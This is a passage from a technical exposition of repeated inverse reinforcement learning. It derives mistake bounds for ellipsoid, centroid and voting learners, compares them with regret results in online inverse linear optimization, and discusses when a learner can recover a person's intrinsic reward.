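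The algorithm also doesn't use all the information in each demonstration. After Task 2 the robot knows R and knows that it lost more than 0.1, so it could infer that the reward for crowds is below −0.7. The algorithm records only that this reward is at most −1/3, the value at the old centre. But a cut at the exact limit would pass arbitrarily close to θ* in some tasks, and the proof of the mistake bound requires every cut to stay some distance from θ*.

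### Why the mistakes must run out

Each mistake reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion. The ellipsoid always contains a small neighbourhood of θ*, so its volume cannot fall below that neighbourhood's, which limits the number of mistakes.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake. By definition, the demonstrated policy beats the learner's by more than ε under the true rewards:

(θ* + R) · (x* − x) > ε.

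The learner chose x because it was the best policy for c + R, so under those rewards the demonstrated policy is no better:

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

So θ* is in the half that the learner keeps, and the new ellipsoid contains it too. Because R cancels, the task reward can be arbitrarily large and can change in every task. The argument also doesn't depend on the number of policies. x* doesn't have to be the best policy, only one that beats the learner's by more than ε under the true rewards.

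The second inequality depends on the learner taking R into account. The paper's listing of the algorithm omits R and has the learner maximise c · x, which must be a misprint, since the proof uses c + R. A learner that followed the listing literally could rule out θ*. Suppose the park robot's ellipsoid is centred at (−7/9, 1/9), and the robot gets a task reward of 1 for time in a crowd. It can spend all its time in the crowd or none. The person would go in, because 1 − 0.8 is positive. A robot that ignored R would stay out and lose 0.2. It would then keep only crowd rewards of at least −7/9, which excludes the true value of −0.8.

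For the next step, Amin and colleagues use a result from the literature on linear programming. If an ellipsoid in d dimensions is cut through its centre, the smallest ellipsoid containing either half has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the original volume.

Goemans proves this first for a ball of radius 1. Suppose the learner keeps the half where the first coordinate is positive. The new ellipsoid has its centre at 1/(d + 1) on the first axis. It reaches d/(d + 1) from there along that axis and d/√(d² − 1) in every other direction. This is just enough to include the tip of the half-ball, because 1/(d + 1) + d/(d + 1) = 1. It also passes through the rim of the flat face, because for a point there the left-hand side of the ellipsoid's equation is

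1/d² + (d² − 1)/d² = 1.

An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of its reaches along its axes, so the cut multiplies the volume by

d/(d + 1) · [ d²/(d² − 1) ]^((d−1)/2).

For d = 2 this is 0.77, the ratio in the park. Goemans gets the simpler expression from the fact that 1 + z is less than e^z unless z is 0. The first factor is 1 − 1/(d + 1), which is less than e^(−1/(d+1)). The expression in square brackets is 1 + 1/(d² − 1), so the second factor is less than e^(1/(2(d+1))). Their product is less than e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which for d = 2 is 0.85. The result holds for all ellipsoids as well as balls, since a linear map can turn any ellipsoid into a ball and changes all volumes in the same proportion.

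**What the cuts never remove.** If a cut removes some reward θ, then (θ − c) · (x* − x) < 0. (Amin and colleagues print θ + c at this point, but the argument needs θ − c, which is what Belogolovsky and colleagues have in their version of the proof.) Subtracting this from the inequality for θ* gives

(θ* − θ) · (x* − x) > ε.

The left-hand side is at most the largest difference between corresponding entries of θ* and θ, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x* − x. That sum is at most 2, because the absolute values of the entries in each policy's vector sum to at most 1. So at least one entry of θ differs from the same entry of θ* by more than ε/2.

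In other words, no cut removes any part of the box that extends ε/2 from θ* in every coordinate. In the park, the robot will never discard a reward between −0.85 and −0.75 for crowds combined with one between −0.25 and −0.15 for grass. If θ* is at a corner of the original cube, part of this box lies outside the cube, and perhaps outside the first ellipsoid. Even then, the part inside the cube is a box with sides of length ε/2, which contains a ball of radius ε/4.

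**Counting the mistakes.** The learner starts with a ball of radius √d, and its ellipsoid always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of the two volumes is (4√d/ε)ᵈ. If M is the number of mistakes, then M reductions by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))) or stronger must fit within that ratio:

M / (2(d + 1)) ≤ d · ln(4√d/ε).

Multiplying out gives the bound that Amin and colleagues state as their Theorem 2, here with its constants:

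M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

Nothing in the argument concerns the order of the tasks, their similarity or their number, so the bound holds against an adversary too.

### How many mistakes the bound allows

The number of unknowns affects the bound much more than the tolerance does.

| Unknowns (d) | Volume left after each cut | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 48 | 76 |
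| 10 | 95.1% | 1,065 | 1,571 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 121,000 | 168,000 |

The bound has a factor of d because the region has to shrink in d dimensions, and a factor of d + 1 because each cut removes a smaller fraction of the volume as d grows. With 100 unknowns, each mistake removes only half a per cent of the volume. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only 2d(d + 1) · ln 10 to the bound, which is about 28 mistakes for two unknowns.

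For small d, rounding in the proof loosens the bound noticeably. Using the exact ratio of 0.77 instead of 0.85 lowers the bound for the robot in the park from 48 mistakes to 30. The reduction is about 9 per cent with ten unknowns and 1 per cent with a hundred. Whether a different algorithm could make far fewer mistakes is a separate question.

Using features greatly lowers the bound. For the car on a 100 by 100 grid, with a separate unknown for every position but one, the bound is 1.7 billion mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1. With five features instead, it is about 366 at the rescaled tolerance of 0.02.

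Belogolovsky and colleagues extended the algorithm to preferences that vary with context, as they might between an ambulance and a bus. A context is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and an unknown matrix W converts it into weights on the features. W is the same in every context, so the learner can keep an ellipsoid of possible matrices and cut it in the same way. The proof still works after adjusting for the scale of the values and replacing d with the number of entries in W, which is already 100 for a model with ten context variables and ten features.

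Belogolovsky and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The features were the car's speed, whether it had collided with another car and whether it was on the road. There were three context variables, so W had nine entries. A simulated expert followed the protocol of repeated IRL, with a new context in each task. They compared the ellipsoid algorithm with two methods that adjust W in small steps to make the expert's behaviour look better relative to the learner's.

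All three methods eventually matched the expert's value, but the ellipsoid algorithm needed the most demonstrations. The theoretical guarantees suggested it would need the fewest. Belogolovsky and colleagues point out that those guarantees don't apply to the other two methods in this experiment, because these could reuse all the earlier demonstrations after each new one. The ellipsoid algorithm uses each demonstration for a single cut and keeps only the updated centre and matrix. This probably explains much of the difference, although one small simulation can't show how the methods compare in general.

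### Timing, size and computation

The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. After Task 2, the robot in the park still estimates that time on grass is slightly good. It might work for years before this matters in a task, such as a choice between a route entirely on grass, (0, 1), and an empty path, (0, 0), with no task reward. It then takes the grass, loses 0.2, and moves its centre to about (−0.87, −0.36). A long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks have been easy for the learner's current guess. If no task ever tests the guess about grass, it stays wrong and the bound still holds.

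The bound is more reassuring the more tasks there are. With ten unknowns and a million tasks, the learner makes a mistake in at most about one task in a thousand. With a hundred unknowns, someone who sets one task a day would need more than 300 years to reach 121,000 tasks, so the bound doesn't rule out a mistake every day for a lifetime.

With a tolerance of 0.1, a loss of 0.11 and a loss of 3 each count as one mistake, but the proof does imply a limit on each loss. Since the learner's policy is the best one for c + R, its loss can't exceed (θ* − c) · (x* − x), which is at most twice the largest error in any entry of c. If the centre is inside the original cube, no entry can be wrong by more than 2, so no loss can exceed 4, or forty times the tolerance, however large the task rewards are.

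The centre can leave the cube because the ellipsoids extend beyond it. Amin and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they need to limit the error for a later result. Whenever an entry of the centre is above 1 or below −1, the learner makes an extra cut through the centre and discards the side farther from the cube. The cut removes no point of the cube and requires no demonstration. It also reduces the volume by at least the usual factor, so the bound applies to the total number of mistakes and extra cuts.

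Gollapudi and colleagues use the sum of all losses as their measure, which *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) and similar work call regret. For problems like theirs, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proves that the lowest expected regret any learner can guarantee is of order √d for any number of rounds from d upward.

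Updating the ellipsoid takes little computation. With 100 unknowns, the matrix has 10,000 entries, and the learner changes it only after a mistake. Planning takes more, because the learner has to find the best policy for c + R in every task, including those where it makes no mistake. When Belogolovsky and colleagues timed two other IRL methods on a grid of 12 squares, computing the optimal policy took most of the time in both. They note that planning takes more computation as the MDP grows. The mistake bound does not account for planning time.

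Amin and colleagues ran no experiments. One reviewer of their paper found it hard to judge at such an early stage whether the approach would be tractable in interesting domains, and another would have liked some empirical results.

In large problems, the learner will have to make do with an approximate planner. The proof can accommodate one if its error is well below the tolerance. Suppose the planner returns a policy that may be worse than the best one for c + R by as much as δ. The inequality for a mistake then becomes

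(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε − δ.

If δ is half of ε, the box that the cuts never touch is half as wide, and the bound rises to 2d(d + 1) · ln(8√d/ε), an increase of about 8 mistakes for two unknowns and about 150 for ten. If δ is larger than ε, the right-hand side is negative, and a cut may remove θ* from the ellipsoid. The learner would then search the wrong region, and the bound would no longer apply.

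Rounding errors in the update are easier to handle. The formula for g contains a square root, which a computer usually can't store exactly, so Goemans suggests making each new ellipsoid slightly larger than necessary. He gives e^(−1/(3(d+1))) as an example of a volume reduction factor that would still be good enough. With that factor, the bound would be one and a half times as large, or about 73 mistakes in the park.

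## How few mistakes are possible

The ellipsoid algorithm's mistake bound grows with the square of d, the number of unknowns. Amin and colleagues also proved that when nature chooses the tasks, it can make any learner err on the order of d log(1/ε) times. This lower bound is smaller than the ellipsoid bound by a factor of at least d. The gap comes from the algorithm, because a learner that acts on a different central point of the remaining region makes at most about 2.2 · d · ln(4/ε) mistakes, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

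### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

In the proof of the lower bound, nature chooses tasks that each test one unknown. Each task offers two policies. One has a vector of zeros, so it is worth 0 whatever the rewards are. The other puts all its weight on unknown j, so it is worth θ*(j) + R(j). Nature also chooses R, so the learner has to decide whether θ*(j) is above or below a threshold, −R(j), that nature controls.

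Amin and colleagues draw each entry of θ* uniformly at random between −1 and 1. For the first d tasks R is 0, and nature goes through the unknowns in turn. The learner has no evidence about any of the signs, so whichever policy it picks is the worse one half the time. Afterwards it knows the sign, roughly speaking. If θ*(j) is positive, nature sets R(j) to −1/2 for the next pass, so that θ*(j) + R(j) is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, and the learner has to guess again. On the third pass the range is −1/4 to 1/4, and so on. These values of R tell the learner nothing new, because nature bases them only on what the learner already knows.

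The game ends when the range is so short that a wrong choice is worse than the best one by at most ε. Each pass roughly halves the range, so there are about log₂(1/ε) passes. The first has nearly d/2 mistakes, and later ones have fewer because more of the wrong choices fall within the tolerance. Amin and colleagues count only passes in which the chance of a mistake is at least a quarter, and they allow for the effect of the tolerance on what the learner finds out. This leaves log₂(2/(5ε)) passes, rounded down, with at least d/4 mistakes in each on average. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to five mistakes.

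That count is conservative, since playing the same game to its end gives an average of about 15 mistakes. Nature can force more from a learner that never randomises, such as the ellipsoid algorithm, because it can predict every choice and pick a θ* that makes them wrong. A mistake on a range of length L leaves a range of length L/2 − ε, so the lengths are 2, 0.9 and 0.35. The next is 0.075, where the loss from a wrong choice is below the tolerance and doesn't count as a mistake. Nature can therefore force three mistakes per unknown, or 30 in all.

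The factor of d appears because each demonstration concerns only one unknown. When the learner chooses the tasks, a single demonstration can provide information about every state, so the number of demonstrations needed no longer depends on d.

### The same game in a decision process

The proof works with abstract vectors, and not every set of vectors comes from a Markov decision process, so a learner might do better on decision processes than on the abstract problem. Amin and colleagues rule this out with a lemma that converts any task into a decision process if the task's vectors have no negative entries and each vector's entries sum to at most 1.

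The agent starts in the reference state, whose reward is 0, and it can never leave any other state once it gets there. Let x be one of the vectors and s the sum of its entries. The matching action keeps the agent in the reference state with probability

(1 − s) / (1 − γs)

and moves it to state j with probability

(1 − γ) · x(j) / (1 − γs).

An agent that always chooses this action has exactly the occupancy x. For example, if x = (0.5, 0) and γ = 0.9, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, and otherwise moves to the first state for good. It spends half its discounted time in each state.

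The agent can produce both vectors in the lower bound without randomness. It produces the vector of zeros by staying in the reference state forever, and the other by moving to state j in one step, after which it cannot return. Two actions are therefore enough, and the number of unavoidable mistakes in real decision processes also grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Acting on the centroid

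Each time the ellipsoid algorithm encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, it adds back some volume that it had ruled out. A learner can avoid this by keeping the exact region that its mistakes have left and acting on the region's centroid, the average of all its points. Grünbaum's theorem states that any plane through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Each mistake therefore leaves at most 63 per cent of the region, in any number of dimensions. With ten unknowns, the corresponding figure for the ellipsoid algorithm is 95 per cent.

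With the centroid as c, the rest of the argument carries over from the ellipsoid bound, and no cut removes any part of the box that extends ε/2 from θ* in every coordinate. The part of this box inside the original cube has sides of at least ε/2, so the region's volume never falls below (ε/2)ᵈ. The cube's volume is 2ᵈ. After M mistakes,

(1 − 1/e)ᴹ · 2ᵈ ≥ (ε/2)ᵈ.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ d · ln(4/ε) / 0.459 ≈ 2.18 · d · ln(4/ε).

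For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 80 mistakes, compared with 1,065 for the ellipsoid algorithm. For the car on a 100 by 100 grid it falls from 1.7 billion to about 80,000, and with five features from 366 to 57. The centroid also can't leave the cube, so the learner doesn't need the extra cuts that bring the ellipsoid's centre back. (The ellipsoid figures are only upper limits, and that algorithm may do better than its guarantee.)

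The delivery robot in the park shows the difference on a small scale. Its region starts as a square. After the mistake in Task 1, the region is a triangle with half the area, and its centroid happens to be (−1/3, 1/3), the same as the centre of the ellipse. The robot therefore makes the same mistake in Task 2. The second cut runs parallel to one side of the triangle and removes four ninths of it, the smallest share that Grünbaum's theorem allows in two dimensions. This leaves 28 per cent of the square, whereas the ellipse still had 59 per cent of its original area at that point.

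Cutting a region through its centroid is an old idea in optimisation, though Amin and colleagues don't discuss it. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, note that such methods get within ε of a function's lowest value after a number of queries proportional to d log(1/ε). That guarantee covers only the best query, but the argument for repeated IRL requires a limit on the total number of bad ones, which comes from the box around θ*.

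### A vote among candidate rewards

The closest published mistake bound appears to be in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026). The learner sees one correct answer per round but never finds out whether its own answer was also correct. It keeps a grid of candidate rewards, each with a weight. In the simplest version, which uses a single tolerance, a candidate accepts every policy that is nearly optimal under it, and the learner picks the policy whose accepting candidates have the most total weight. After a demonstration, the learner deletes the candidates that reject the demonstrated policy and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the policy the learner picked.

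The total weight never grows, because the learner's own policy had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. Some candidate close to θ* survives every demonstration, and its weight doubles at every mistake, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. In repeated IRL, the learner can ignore approved tasks, and a grid of (4/ε)ᵈ candidates is fine enough, so the learner makes at most d · log₂(4/ε) mistakes.

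| Unknowns (d) | Mistakes nature can force if the learner never randomises | Limit for the vote | Limit for the centroid | Limit for the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 48 |
| 10 | 30 | 53 | 80 | 1,065 |
| 100 | 300 | 532 | 804 | 121,000 |

All the figures are for a tolerance of 0.1. With ten unknowns, the best possible guarantee for a learner that never randomises is thus between 30 and 53 mistakes. The vote is impractical, though, because its grid would have 40¹⁰ candidates, about ten quadrillion, and finding the policy with the most votes is not an ordinary planning problem. The centroid learner only has to plan for one reward, c + R.

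More informative feedback would reduce the number of mistakes further. Cai and colleagues proved, for a closely related problem, that a learner who is told the size of each error makes at most d errors. The same reasoning applies here. If the person states the exact loss after a mistake, the learner can subtract the part due to R and obtain an equation for θ* instead of an inequality. A guess that satisfies all the earlier equations can fail only when x* − x is not a linear combination of earlier differences, which can happen at most d times. With ten unknowns, the limit would be 10 mistakes, but the person would have to state each loss exactly.

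### What a centroid costs to compute

Unlike the ellipsoid algorithm, the centroid learner has to store every cut and find the average point of a region with many faces. Exact methods for finding this point require a very large amount of computation as d grows.

In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimated the running time of a centroid method that Gollapudi and colleagues designed for recommending routes. With d unknowns and T rounds, each round takes on the order of d⁵T³ steps or more, because the region can gain a face in every round. For ten unknowns and a thousand rounds, that is 10¹⁴ steps per round. Repeated IRL avoids the dependence on T because the region gains a face only after a mistake. With ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the region never has more than 100 faces, including 20 from the original cube. The learner also recomputes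 the centroid only after a mistake.

Sampling makes the calculation manageable in higher dimensions. A random walk inside the region, which only has to check that each step satisfies all the inequalities, produces points spread almost evenly over it. Their average is close to the centroid. Gollapudi and colleagues quote a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts that miss the centroid by a distance t. The smaller side then still has at least

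1/e − 2(d + 1) · t / w

of the volume, where w is the region's width in the direction of the miss. With ten unknowns, a miss of 1/220 of the width lowers the guaranteed share from 0.37 to 0.27, and the limit rises from 80 mistakes to 118. The sampling error doesn't endanger θ*, because the learner plans for the sampled average and cuts through that same point.

### Research that adds up the losses

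Gollapudi and colleagues' work on routes belongs to a separate line of research, online inverse linear optimisation, which studies almost the same feedback. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who sees which treatment an attending physician picks for each patient but never hears the reasons. The physician always maximises the same unknown linear objective. There is no separate task reward, and the measure of performance is regret, the sum of all the losses.

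Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider started this work in 2017, the year of the repeated IRL paper. They adjusted the learner's guess by gradient descent and proved that regret grows no faster than √T. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021), Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel lowered this bound to one logarithmic in T. Their method bases each decision on the circumcentre of a region of possible objectives. Much like the learner in repeated IRL, it does not update the region when a decision was nearly optimal.

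Gollapudi and colleagues enlarged the region by 1/T on all sides and acted on the centroid of the result. If the region is narrower than 50d/T in the direction of the cut, the round adds very little regret, and all such rounds together add at most about 50d. In any other round, the cut removes at least a tenth of the enlarged region, which can happen only on the order of d log T times. Sakaue and colleagues matched this guarantee with the online Newton step, which needs much less computation, and the amount per round doesn't depend on T.

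By 2026 the open question was whether total regret could stay below a modest limit forever. Dewasurendra proved that it could, by adding votes at many tolerances. Cai and colleagues then reported an efficient algorithm found by Cogentic, an AI system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cogentic produced the main result from a single prompt, and the human authors verified the proof. The algorithm moves its guess in the direction x* − x after each demonstration, taking long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in well-explored ones. It never excludes any objective. Gupta and colleagues improved the method so that it stops treating a direction as well explored once the guess has moved far along it.

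| Work | Order of total regret | How the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| *Contextual Inverse Optimization* | d⁴ log T | Circumcentre of the possible objectives |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | Centroid of an enlarged region |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | Online Newton step |
| Dewasurendra | d | Vote at many tolerances |
| Cai and colleagues | d | Steps that shorten in explored directions |
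| *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* | √d, on average | Random draw from a computed distribution |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | As in Cai and colleagues, with forgetting |

These orders apply when the objective and the options are vectors of length at most 1. The last two methods in the table reach the lowest order possible.

This research seems to have developed independently of repeated IRL. Neither Gollapudi and colleagues nor Dewasurendra cites Amin and colleagues, and the histories given by Cai and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues begin with Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider. But the contextual version of the ellipsoid algorithm by Belogolovsky and colleagues builds directly on the 2017 paper by Amin and colleagues.

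**Contextual search** is a related problem that first arose in pricing. A learner receives a description of a product, guesses its value under a fixed but unknown set of weights, and is told only whether the guess was too high or too low. The tasks in Amin and colleagues' lower bound are questions of this kind, because with two policies the learner knows in advance which difference x* − x a mistake would reveal. With more policies the learner doesn't know the difference in advance, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that existing algorithms for contextual search relied on knowing it. Cai and colleagues report that the best possible limit on the number of contextual search guesses that miss by more than ε is also of order d log(1/ε), even when the feedback may be wrong a fixed number of times.

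### When a regret bound limits mistakes

A limit on regret implies a limit on mistakes. If the total loss can never exceed B, fewer than B/ε tasks can each have a loss above ε. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm can handle repeated IRL because R cancels as before and the learner can skip approved tasks. With their constants, and if the possible rewards form a cube, it makes fewer than 12.75 · d/ε mistakes.

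For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, this limit is 1,275, slightly higher than the ellipsoid algorithm's. For a hundred unknowns it is 12,750, about a tenth of the ellipsoid algorithm's. This algorithm also needs no centroids. But its limit is inversely proportional to the tolerance, so reducing the tolerance to 0.01 makes it ten times as high, while the ellipsoid algorithm's limit rises by less than half.

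Conversely, a limit on mistakes at one tolerance is a poor guide to regret, because it ignores losses below that tolerance. Dewasurendra ran a simulation with two unknowns in which an adversary picked the available task with the largest loss in each of 512 rounds. The average total loss was 88.9 for a voting learner with a single tolerance of 1/4, 21.3 for one with a tolerance of 1/32, and 2.1 for the learner that combined nine tolerances.

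A mistake bound that holds at every tolerance at once limits regret. If at most d · log₂(4/u) rounds have loss above u, for every u, then integrating over u gives total regret of order d, independent of T. Dewasurendra's proof works this way. The centroid argument can't give such a bound, because its box around θ* is guaranteed to survive only cuts made after a loss above ε. Cuts made after smaller losses can remove parts of the box. Gollapudi and colleagues proved only that acting on the centroid of the exact region keeps regret below a bound exponential in d log d, and they left open whether the true regret is lower.

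Nature's game with one unknown at a time shows why the tolerance affects the number of mistakes and the total loss so differently. The largest losses in its three passes are 1, 0.45 and 0.175. A stricter tolerance adds passes, and each pass adds one mistake per unknown. But the losses roughly halve with each pass and never total more than 2 per unknown.

The number of mistakes that nature can force grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero. Bounding the number of imperfect choices, however small the loss, therefore requires a further assumption about the tasks. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) assumes that under some objective, not necessarily the true one, the expert's choice always beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This holds when the options are whole-number quantities within fixed limits and the best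 option is always unique, as in many scheduling problems. With this margin, the online Newton step makes only finitely many imperfect choices, even over unlimited rounds. Repeated IRL usually has no such margin, because state occupancies can vary continuously from task to task, so a tolerance is needed instead.

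## Recovering the reward itself

A learner can go for years without a mistake and still be wrong about θ*, as the delivery robot in the park could be about grass. Knowing θ* is therefore a separate goal from acting well, and a harder one. It is also more useful, because a learner that knows θ* closely enough will behave well in any task, and Amin and colleagues point out that the person can then stop checking its proposals. Sometimes the reward itself is what someone wants to study. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who wants to know how much customers value various offers.

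Whether the learner can recover θ* depends on how much control it has over the tasks. A few demonstrations are enough if it can choose the tasks freely, regardless of the number of states, but it may never find θ* if it has no control.

### Rewards that always lead to the same behaviour

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Nobody can tell such rewards apart by watching an agent, but confusing them does no harm. They call this representational unidentifiability. They call it experimental unidentifiability when several rewards fit everything observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, like the two explanations in the maze with squares x and y. Observing the agent in more environments can remove the experimental kind.

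In the 2016 study, the agent pursues only one reward, so Amin and Singh remove that reward's arbitrary baseline and scale. They convert each reward to a standard form by subtracting the lowest entry from every entry and then dividing by the highest resulting entry. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two rewards are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their standard forms match. Suppose two standard forms both assign 1 to the best state and 0 to the worst, but the first assigns 0.4 to a third state and the second assigns it 0.6. In some environment, the agent can choose between the third state and an even chance of the best or worst one. An agent with the first reward gambles, and an agent with the second takes the third state.

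Amin and colleagues changed the definition in 2017 to allow for task rewards. Two intrinsic rewards θ and θ′ are now equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every R. Their Proposition 1 shows that this happens only when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state. The scale of θ is no longer arbitrary, because R has known units. In the parking example, halving the penalty for the tight space changed where the person would park.

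Amin and colleagues prove the proposition with a task reward that cancels one of the two intrinsic rewards. If θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, let R = −θ′. A person with intrinsic reward θ′ is then indifferent between all policies. For a person with intrinsic reward θ, the total reward θ − θ′ differs between at least two states, so this person has a strict preference in an environment that offers a choice between those states.

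A known R also resolves the case of the all-zero reward, which Amin and Singh had to set aside. Someone with no intrinsic preferences does whatever R favours, and the learner can observe that.

The recovered reward is in the right units only if the person gives R the weight that the learner assumes. If the person gives it half that weight, the learner will recover 2θ* instead of θ*. This does no harm as long as the weight stays the same, because θ* + R/2 and 2θ* + R have the same optimal policies.

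Later papers have described the two results as if they were the same. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes both as recovering the reward up to a scaling and a shift, which is correct only for the 2016 result. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes both as recovering it up to a shift, which is correct only for the 2017 result.

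### When the learner chooses every task

When the learner chooses both the environment and R, the method in Amin and colleagues' Theorem 1 finds every entry of θ* to within ε using on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations.

The learner uses the same simple environment throughout. The person starts in a random state other than the reference state, and can either stay there forever or move to the reference state, which has a reward of 0 and no way out. If the demonstrated occupancy of a state s is zero, the person chose to leave it, so θ*(s) + R(s) is at most 0. If the occupancy is positive, the person stayed, and the sum is at least 0. One demonstration shows, for every state, whether θ*(s) lies above or below −R(s). The learner can set this threshold separately for each state, so it places each threshold in the middle of the remaining range of possible values for θ*(s).

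Suppose the robot in the park could set tasks like this, with the empty paths as the reference state. The true rewards are −0.8 for crowds and −0.2 for grass.

| Task | Threshold for crowds | Person's choice | Range left for crowds | Threshold for grass | Person's choice | Range left for grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Leave | −1 to 0 | 0 | Leave | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leave | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 | Stay | −0.5 to 0 |
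| 3 | −0.75 | Leave | −1 to −0.75 | −0.25 | Stay | −0.25 to 0 |
| 4 | −0.875 | Stay | −0.875 to −0.75 | −0.125 | Leave | −0.25 to −0.125 |

After m tasks, the midpoint of each range is within 1/2ᵐ of the true value. Seven tasks are therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.01, because 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. In the park, the two estimates after seven tasks are −0.805 and −0.195. Seven tasks would still be enough with a thousand more states.

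The learner needs even fewer demonstrations if the goal is only to avoid mistakes. At a tolerance of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.05 is enough, which takes five demonstrations. When nature chooses the tasks and there are a hundred unknowns, it can force a learner that never randomises to make 300 mistakes.

The comparison makes the first learner look somewhat better than it is, because each of its demonstrations records a decision in every state. A single trajectory in this environment starts in one state and reveals one decision, so seven decisions about each of a hundred unknown states would take at least 700 trajectories. The environment is also hard to set up outside a simulation, because the person must be able to step from any state straight to the reference state. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of tasks is a strong assumption.

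### Changing only the environment

Amin and Singh's earlier method uses no task reward. The learner controls only the transition probabilities and has to take its unit of measurement from the reward itself, using the difference in reward between the best and worst states.

The learner first finds the best and worst states with knockout tournaments. In each environment, it pairs up the candidates, and from either state in a pair the agent can stay or switch to the other. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

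Next, the learner makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state s, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the reward of s is no higher than the gamble's average reward. The learner adjusts α separately for each state to close in on the value at which the agent is indifferent. Economists have long used such choices to measure people's preferences, usually by asking them directly, whereas the learner here only observes what the agent does.

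The number of environments is of order log(d/ε), where d is now the number of states. With 100 states, each of the two tournaments takes seven rounds. Six rounds of gambles then determine every other state's reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 20 environments. With a million states, the total is 46.

**A limited choice of environments.** Real experimenters can't set transition probabilities at will. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze, but can't make a mouse reach the opposite corner in one step. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a learner with a fixed list of possible environments and a limit on how many it can try.

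The learner tries to minimize the volume of rewards that fit all its observations. For each environment on the list, it calculates how much volume the least informative behaviour the agent could show there would rule out. It then picks the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

This greedy rule plans only one environment ahead, but it can't do much worse than a strategy that plans further. This is because observations have diminishing returns. An observation never rules out more volume later than it would have earlier, since some of the rewards it excludes may already be gone. Amin and Singh prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n · ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume. When ε is one per cent of V, that is about 4.6 times as many environments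 as the best strategy uses.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on mazes built on 10-by-10 grids. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner could place walls, and it saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. They measured error as the largest difference between the true and estimated reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the learner chose its mazes | Number of mazes | Average error |
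|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Best random method | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

For the single-maze result, Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with several settings of Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, and reported the best combination. Its error was still more than half of the largest reward.

An estimate that got the large reward exactly right and missed all five small ones would have an error of 1. With 25 random mazes, the typical error was 0.97, about as large as the small rewards, whereas the greedy learner's was 0.27, so it could usually distinguish them from zero. Progress with random mazes also seemed to stall, and Amin and Singh suggest that, after a while, there was nothing new to learn from typical random mazes.

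The greedy learner in this test approximated the greedy rule because computing it exactly was impractical. At each step, it compared only ten randomly generated mazes and used 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes.

### When the learner has less control

When nature chooses the tasks, it can choose ones that never reveal θ*, so Amin and colleagues prove only a conditional result. Their Proposition 2 shows that if a learner can no longer make a mistake in any possible task, however it breaks ties, then every entry of its estimate c is within ε of the corresponding entry of θ*.

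To see why, suppose the estimate c is wrong by more than ε in entry j. Nature can set R = −c, so that c + R is zero and the learner considers all policies equally good. Nature then offers two policies, one worth 0 and one that spends all its time in state j. The true value of the second is θ*(j) − c(j), which is either above ε or below −ε. One policy is therefore worse than the other by more than ε, and the learner may pick it. The argument doesn't depend on the tie, since a slight change to R would make the learner strictly prefer the worse policy.

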